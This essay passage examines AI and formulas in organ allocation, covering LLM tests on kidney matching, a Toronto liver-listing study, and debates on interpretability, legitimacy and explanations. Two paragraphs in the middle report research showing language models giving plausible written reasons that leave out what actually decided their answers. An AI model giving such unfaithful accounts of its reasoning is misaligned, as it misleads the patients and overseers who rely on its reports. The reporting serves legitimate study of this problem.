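In the simpler task, each model judged whether a kidney suited a patient, for 25 pairs of kidneys and patients. The right answer depended on compatible blood types, a height difference under 12.5 cm and a weight difference under 15 kg. The models were right 69 to 78 percent of the time when the instructions left out these criteria, and 80 to 88 percent when they included them. Adding worked examples improved Claude's accuracy and, slightly, Gemini's, but lowered GPT-4o's from 88 to 75 percent. Answering "no" every time would have scored 60 percent,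 and a few lines of ordinary code would have scored 100. All three models are now well out of date, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that a small change in the instructions could make a model worse.

In the harder task, the models either chose one patient or ranked all 15 for each of 20 kidneys, and every patient was a suitable match. The team shuffled the order of the patients three times and repeated each order five times. They did this both with and without blood type, height and weight, for a total of 600 trials per model. With all the facts included, a patient's position typically varied from trial to trial by about three places for GPT-4o and by one to one and a half places for the other two models. A patient could therefore lose an offer only because someone ran the model again.

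A team in Toronto tested AI on an earlier step, deciding whether to put a patient on the liver list. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* describes a simulated selection committee in which separate AI agents played a liver specialist, a surgeon, a cardiologist and a social worker. The study, published in April 2026, used a database of about 8,400 liver transplant candidates from 2004 to 2023. The researchers analysed the outcomes of transplant recipients and created simulated patients, including some with conditions that automatically rule out surgery. The system correctly identified patients who should not have a transplant 98 percent of the time. It predicted survival benefit with 92 percent accuracy at six months and 95 percent at one year. Many of its errors involved cancer or a complicated medical history.

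These numbers are less impressive than they look. Conditions that automatically rule out a transplant are the easiest reasons to refuse one, whereas real committees disagree mostly about borderline patients. Most people who get a new liver survive the first year, so a system that approved everyone without such a condition would also have been right most of the time. The team counted an approval as an error if the patient died within six months or a year, which measures survival after a transplant rather than the benefit of having one. An international trial under way at several hospitals should be more informative, especially if it includes patients whom real committees turned down.

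There is still a reasonable case for trying AI at this step. UHN hopes it will reduce the subjectivity and bias that make decisions vary between hospitals. Selection committees have no public formula and often give patients little explanation, so even an opaque AI system could leave patients no worse informed than they are now. Replacing MELD, which is a public formula, with a model that nobody could interpret would be a larger loss.

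The public may accept some opacity. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey in which most UK participants supported using AI to allocate livers and valued accuracy, consistency and impartiality above interpretability. The paper argues that it might be wrong not to use AI if it proved more accurate and consistent. That is a fair argument against a law requiring every medical model to be interpretable. But the survey preceded ChatGPT, and when the same researchers tried ChatGPT on liver allocation, its answers were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. The gain in accuracy may also be small, as it was when the OPTN tried adding every available factor to its kidney survival score.

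### What opacity adds to the problems of a formula

An opaque model would have all the problems of a published formula, because someone would still have to choose what it predicts and what data it learns from. It would also make some of those problems harder to see.

The weights would be harder to find in a neural network. When the OPTN raised the lung score's weight on distance from 10 to 15 points, patients and doctors could calculate who would lose priority. A neural network can also trade distance against other factors, but no single number in it sets the weight on distance. Its developers could change the trade-off by retraining the model on new data, without anyone proposing the change or voting on it. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues describe a way to limit this, in which a complex model predicts survival and a simple rule uses that prediction with public weights that people could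 debate as they do now.

The predictions could still contain faults. Researchers traced the UK liver score's cancer fault by running the same simulated patients with and without the disease. This test requires access to the model but not the ability to read it, so it would also work on a neural network. However, thinking of every test worth running would be harder with a network. It could undervalue only patients who have cancer, low sodium and an unusual blood type, and testers might never try that combination. Finding the cause would also take longer, since researchers had an obvious place to look in the UK score, which has two separate sets of regression models.

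Language models add a newer problem because they can justify a decision fluently with reasons that did not produce it. Murray and colleagues report that all three models ranked women higher when blood type, height and weight were missing, although the models' written reasons did not show this. However, the detailed results show the shift only for Claude and GPT-4o, while Gemini's average score for women went down. The women in the sample may also have waited longer or lived closer to the donor, and the models often cited waiting time and distance. To show that sex itself made the difference, the team would have had to change only the patient's sex and run the case again.

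Anthropic researchers ran a cleaner test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent. Both models are now old and the test did not involve organ allocation, but it shows that a sensible explanation can leave out the fact that decided the answer.

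People do this too. Some OPO employees recorded "time constraints" as the reason for skipping patients whether or not it was true. Researchers can test a model in a way they can't test a person, by changing one fact about a patient and running the same case a thousand times. If a hospital used a language model to rank Dunn, it would need to run a test like this before answering him, because the EU court requires an account of the principles "actually applied" and the model's own written reasons are not reliable evidence of those principles.

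## Whether interpretability settles disputes about legitimacy

Even if the hospital explains Dunn's rank completely and accurately, he may think that the rule is wrong, or that the people who wrote it had no right to decide who gets a liver. These are complaints about legitimacy, which can be normative or perceived. Normative legitimacy is the right of a body or procedure to decide for others. Perceived legitimacy is people's acceptance of that right, which researchers can measure with a survey.

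A rule can have more or less acceptance than it deserves. For two decades most kidney doctors accepted the race term in eGFR and many patients had never heard of it, so the kidney rule had more acceptance than it deserved. Two of the OPTN's regions opposed the credit for dialysis before registration, although removing it would have hurt minority patients most, so that credit had too little. An explanation can therefore raise acceptance of a bad rule, or lower acceptance of a rule by exposing an unnoticed fault.

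### The argument for interpretability

One common argument for interpretable models goes like this:

1. People reject a system because they cannot see how it decides.
2. An interpretable model lets them see.
3. People who can see how a system decides can check it against standards they share.
4. So an interpretable model can settle the dispute.

If this argument were right, engineers could do much of the work that committees and courts now do. Each step of the argument is true of some transplant disputes, but all the steps are true of only a few.

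### Do people object because they cannot see the rule?

*Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation* reports interviews with UK kidney patients. Of the 22 who gave a view on whether the system was fair, 17 thought it was. Although details of the scheme were already online, one man with a transplant had a "sneaking suspicion" that somebody was making moral judgements about who got a kidney. He said he would be happier if he knew the process was "absolutely numerical".

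Reading them might have reassured him that no official was picking favourites. But he would also have found moral judgements in the numbers, since somebody had to decide how much a year of waiting should count. He wanted a rule that didn't depend on such judgements, but all scoring rules do.

Most people who objected to the 2026 lung change had a different complaint. The OPTN publishes the old and new weights on the proposal's web page and offers a calculator. In one of the OPTN's May comments, a woman in Washington State wrote that a loved one had type O blood but her score had still dropped, and that most donor lungs would have to travel a long way to reach her. The commenter understood the change well enough, and a clearer account of the formula would not have changed her mind.

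Another commenter, from Oregon, wrote that changing the rule without a clear discussion of the reasons "suggests some favoritism and potential foul play". She could have looked up every weight in the score. She was suspicious because nobody had told her why the weights had changed, and an interpretable model doesn't contain that information.

### Does a readable model let people see?

Interpretability lets people see an allocation algorithm's arithmetic if they know where to look. The UK liver score is a sum of readable regression terms, but the liver doctors treating Sarah Meredith, a patient, didn't know the basics of it.

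The comments on the lung change contain several mistakes. Many people sent a template letter in which they said the five points came from categories describing a patient's medical condition, though some came from the points for children and past donors. The Lung Transplant Foundation calls placement efficiency a "new category", but it has been in the score since 2023. Three of the OPTN's June commenters quoted a sentence saying that geographical priorities "should be prohibited", and one of them attributed it to the Final Rule, which actually lets distance count where other aims require it.

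A subtler mistake concerns patients with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, a rare inherited disease that causes severe bleeding and can destroy the lungs. Donna Appell, commenting for a network of these patients, explained that they often need platelet transfusions, which can leave them with antibodies that rule out many donors. She feared that the lower weight given to antibodies would hurt these patients.

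Patients whose antibodies make compatible donors rare do have reason to worry, mainly because of the new distance scale. Their donors may be far away, and the new scale puts a patient 800 miles from the donor 5.7 points further behind one 40 miles away than the old scale did. The cut in the weight for antibodies, from 5 points to 4.72, can take at most 0.28 of a point from any patient.

Appell could have worked this out from the published formulas, but could not have used them to predict how many fewer transplants such patients would get. Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a tissue-matching laboratory, commented that he could find no modelling of highly sensitised lung patients. Like the patients at Dallas, they needed a forecast of the formulas' effects as well as the formulas themselves.

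### Do people share the standards they would check it against?

Interpretability settles disputes about the legitimacy of an organ allocation algorithm when the problem is a plain error, but when people disagree about what the rule is for, seeing it more clearly doesn't help them agree.

| What people learned about a rule | Did critics and defenders share a standard for judging it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
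| The UK liver score predicted that cancer would lengthen life without a transplant | Mostly, since few people would expect a tumour to do that | NHSBT changed the estimates |
| The race term raised Black patients' kidney results | Eventually, after a long argument among doctors | The OPTN banned it, but people still disagree about the remedy |
| The UK liver score ignores survival beyond five years | No, because the limit helps older patients and hurts younger ones | Still in dispute |
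| LYFT would have moved kidneys from older to younger patients | No | The OPTN gave up most of the forecast gain |
| The lung score now gives more weight to distance | Partly, because everyone wants OPOs to follow the list | Still in dispute |

A 28-year-old and a 62-year-old could agree on every number in the UK calculation and still disagree, each with good reason, about whether the younger patient's later decades should count. The formula is useful for identifying exactly what they disagree about, but it cannot settle who is right. Clear information can even start a dispute, as the LYFT forecast did at Dallas.

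Agreement on a standard isn't enough to settle a dispute either, because somebody with authority has to act on it. The argument for interpretability leaves out this step. Hardly anyone would defend the dialysis loophole in the kidney survival score as fair, but the OPTN has not closed it.

### Replies in favour of interpretable models

None of these failures refutes the best-known case for interpretable models, which Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Many developers build a black box and then a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin points out that the second model must sometimes disagree with the first, because if it always agreed, it could replace the first. Some of its explanations will therefore be wrong, and a person who receives one can't tell whether it is.

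Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or a blood result. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It combines more than a hundred facts using a secret formula, so a typing error can affect someone's liberty without anyone noticing. A few simple rules about age and past offences predicted rearrest about as well. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

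The transplant record supports her, since the OPTN gave up little accuracy by keeping its kidney survival score simple. Her case also depends on people being able to find faults in a model they can read, as outsiders did in the UK liver score and the US heart rule, rather than on their agreeing about it.

A second reply is that open rules make disputes more visible without making them more numerous. Dexter Welch and Anthony Randall sued over the race term only after learning about it in 2023. Judging fairness by the number of lawsuits would therefore have suggested that the system became less fair just as the OPTN was correcting it.

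This reply is right, so the number of disputes is poor evidence for either side. Few people campaign against the committees that decide whom to put on a hospital's waiting list, but that may be because patients have no published criteria to object to, rather than because they consent.

Open rules can also narrow a dispute. The OPTN published the lung weights to four decimal places, and both sides relied on the same simulations. This let them argue about whether a higher weight on distance would make OPOs follow the list, a question that data may eventually answer. If the score had been secret, they would first have had to argue about whether distance had gained weight.

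### What legitimate rationing requires

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied how American health insurers decide which treatments to pay for. In *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002), they start from the fact that fair-minded people disagree about how to ration care, and that no principle both commands agreement and is precise enough to settle real cases. They conclude that people who lose out can still have reason to accept a decision if a fair process produced it. Their account, called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

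- **Publicity:** the decision and the reasons for it are public.
- **Relevance:** the reasons rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the decision-makers meet the other conditions.

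An interpretable model makes the decision public, which is half of the first condition. People still have to supply the rest.

One objection is that the relevance condition excludes too little. In the invented case of Adams, Baker and Cole, fair-minded people could accept urgency, benefit and waiting time as relevant, so the condition wouldn't determine which factor should take priority. Daniels and Sabin could reply that this is why they turned to procedure. A more worrying objection is that a process can satisfy all four conditions while the same powerful people win every time. In 2005, Jennifer Gibson, Douglas Martin and Peter Singer proposed a fifth condition, requiring decision-makers to try to reduce differences in power among the participants. The kidney hearings would have done badly on this condition because they suited people who could fly to an airport hotel.

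Reuben Binns applies a similar idea to software in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018). Public reason, a concept associated with the philosopher John Rawls, requires that rules binding everyone rest on reasons that people with different religious and moral outlooks could all accept. Binns argues that an organisation using an algorithm should be able to give such reasons for the algorithm's results and for its own choice of what counts as good evidence.

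Suppose a liver allocation rule deducted points for heavy drinking. The rule would fail Binns's test if officials adopted it because they considered drinking sinful, but it might pass if they adopted it because drinking predicted a shorter life after transplant. The formula would be the same in both cases, so a patient couldn't learn the officials' reason by reading it.

For this reason, a duty to justify requires more than a duty to explain. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argues that people who want to contest a decision need to know why an organisation built and adopted the system, not only how it reached one result. In Meredith's case, the developers chose the five-year limit because the data were easy to get. That was probably the most useful fact a challenger could have, but no explanation of her own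 score would have included it.

The philosopher Seth Lazar gives explanation a larger role. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), he argues that members of a community must be able to tell whether those with power over them are using it legitimately, and that they can't do this if nobody can explain the systems involved. If he is right, legitimacy requires explanation, which is owed to the public as well as to the patient who was passed over for an organ. The transplant disputes suggest that explanation isn't enough for legitimacy, which is compatible with its being necessary.

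Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban focus on what happens after someone objects. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), they compare existing ways of contesting decisions by whether the law sets out the steps in detail or leaves them open, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also gives people substantive rights. The UK's National Appeals Panel does fairly well by this comparison because it has fixed deadlines and a stated standard for approval, but a patient can't start an appeal. The American comment process is open to everyone, but it doesn't specify what the board would have to find to change its mind.

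### The lung change under the four conditions

The OPTN met part of the publicity condition. It published the new weights, the distance scale, the expected benefits and an admission that the change "will not completely alleviate AOOS". It has been much less open about why the board overruled its lung committee. More than 1,500 people registered for two town halls in the spring of 2026, and the OPTN acknowledged that it could not answer many of their questions during the meetings.

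Even LifeLink of Florida, the OPO that supported the aim of the change, asked the board to acknowledge the committee's recommendation, explain why it had departed from it and say how the committee's expertise would shape what came next. Darren Lahrman signed the comment as LifeLink's executive director, and the OPTN's summary of the November 2025 vote lists him among the board members present. If a board member saw a need for a fuller explanation, patients probably need one too.

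Publicity also requires that the published reasons be the real ones. ISHLT (2026) suspected that HRSA's concerns about introducing composite scores for other organs had influenced the vote. There is some evidence for this, but not much. The board discussed how the change would affect those other scores, and its resolution covered every allocation policy that gives points for placement efficiency, not only the one for lungs.

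The board's main aim easily satisfies the relevance condition, since anyone who might be skipped has reason to want OPOs to follow the list. A higher weight on distance is harder to defend as a means to that aim. Daniels and Sabin also ask for relevant evidence, and nobody had shown that the higher weight would improve compliance. The board wrote in its own summary that the short deadline had "constrained" the modelling.

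The change did best on revision, because the old weights return when it expires unless the board defends it again. Few allocation rules have such a deadline. The arrangements for objecting were worse, because patients could comment only after the new weights had taken effect. The Lung Transplant Foundation got no substantive reply to its February letter, so it resubmitted the letter through the formal route for critical comments. The template letter dates the resubmission to 13 April, more than three weeks before the change took effect.

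Enforcement was the weakest part. HRSA supervises the OPTN but had also pressed for action on AOOS, and critical comments go to HRSA's parent department. No independent body was responsible for checking whether the board's reasons were adequate, and a court would probably have required little more than that they be rational.

Two pages of reasons would not have kept patients in the West from losing offers, so a defender of the board might say they would have changed nothing. But putting its reasons in writing would have committed the board to them. If the board had said how far it expected AOOS to fall and how many extra deaths would lead it to reverse the change, everyone could compare those figures with the results before May 2027.

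### Do explanations make people accept decisions?

Perceived legitimacy is easier to test, because researchers can describe a decision to people and vary one feature at a time. Most experiments find that explanations help. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on recommendations from a police algorithm. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested an explanation of what people would have to do to get the outcome they wanted. Every kind of explanation tested increased trust, including trust-related behaviour.

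The researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an organisation could gain as much trust with an empty explanation as with a good one, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to make systems more legitimate by explaining them.

An experiment published in 1978 by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz suggests a limit to this. Someone asked to go first at a photocopier. For a small job, 60 percent of people agreed without being given a reason, 93 percent agreed when the reason was empty ("because I have to make copies") and 94 percent agreed when it was real. For a large job, 24 percent agreed whether they were given no reason or the empty one, and 42 percent agreed when the reason was real. Patients who need a lung have much more at stake than people waiting for a photocopier, so they may also look harder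 at what they are told.

*What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025) compared explanations with other safeguards and found that people were more willing to accept government algorithms that came with explanations, notice, a hearing and human supervision. The policy area most affected how fair and acceptable people found an algorithm, while accuracy most affected how efficient they thought it was.

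In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and other researchers gave 267 people a loan scenario. Explanations made them feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the process seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight helped. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested two cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, though the effects differed between the cases.

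In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman studied how people judge the legitimacy of companies' decisions. People considered decisions with good outcomes more legitimate, and an appeal process partly made up for a bad outcome. Notices and impact assessments did not help in general.

| Safeguard | Where it improved people's judgements | Where the effect was absent or unreliable |
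|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Police recommendations, loans, government algorithms | Differed between the visa and welfare fraud cases |
| Notice | Government algorithms | Company decisions |
| Human involvement | Government algorithms | Loans |
| Hearing, appeal or other way to contest | Government algorithms, loans, company decisions with bad outcomes | |

The most consistent evidence supports giving people a chance to contest the decision, although the experiments measured different things and none involved organs. Results for human involvement are mixed, perhaps because they depend on who the human is. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that the decision-maker's profile affected how able and honest people thought that person was, which in turn affected how fair they considered the decision. Transplant patients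 might therefore care whether a reviewer is a specialist from another hospital or an official they know nothing about.

Martin and Waldman's most important result is that neither a good outcome nor an appeal process restored the legitimacy of a decision based on an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as the day of the week or race. An honest explanation would reveal such a factor, so a good explanation of a system with a bad rule could, and should, reduce acceptance of that system.

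People who lose a vote also seem to want reasons for the result. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants' willingness to accept an outcome depended less on agreeing with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. Several rejected majority support as an explanation, and one said, "That's not a reason." Patients could say the same about the board's 30 to 2 vote. Another participant admitted to questioning the process only when a proposal failed. This tendency is probably common and hard for any explanation to overcome.

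### From hypothetical cases to patients

Participants in these experiments usually have little to lose, because they only read about a loan or a visa and rate how fair the decision was. A patient may live with the same score for years and depends on the doctors they might complain about. Average ratings also don't show how many people would accept a decision they had been ready to contest.

The survey closest to organ allocation has some of the same limits. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed 172 members of the UK public, and 69.2 percent found AI in liver allocation acceptable. Respondents put accuracy and consistency above interpretability, which is understandable because few of them will ever need a liver transplant, but a patient who has just been passed over for one may care more about knowing the reason.

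But the public matters too, because it supplies the organs. In the same survey, 72.7 percent said that using AI would not make them less likely to donate, which leaves about 27 percent who did not say so. Survey answers are a poor guide to what families decide in a hospital, but Germany's liver scandal suggests that a loss of trust can be followed by a large fall in donation.

Studies of patients and their families are rarer and weaker in design. *Trust in Organ Allocation Systems and Attitudes Toward Organ Donation* surveyed 104 people with kidney failure and 74 relatives, and 46 percent said they did not trust the allocation system. People with less trust were more worried about fairness and transparency, but the survey can't show whether secrecy caused the distrust or distrustful people assumed there was secrecy. The paper reports that relatives trusted the system significantly less than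 patients did (52 percent of relatives had limited trust, against 41 percent of patients, p = 0.04). But a simple comparison using the paper's own counts gives a p-value of about 0.19, so this difference could easily be chance.

In the UK interviews, several kidney patients said they trusted their doctors but would trust them more if they had more information. That fits the experiments on explanations, but the patients were only predicting their own reactions, and no one had yet shown them a calculation that ranked them below someone else.

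A better test would use real notices. American hospitals must now tell every kidney candidate whether they qualify for waiting-time credit. A group of hospitals could randomly assign patients to receive either the standard letter or one that also included the calculation, the reason for the rule and instructions for challenging the result. Researchers could then compare the groups' trust and the number of successful challenges, especially among patients who had just learned that they would get no credit.
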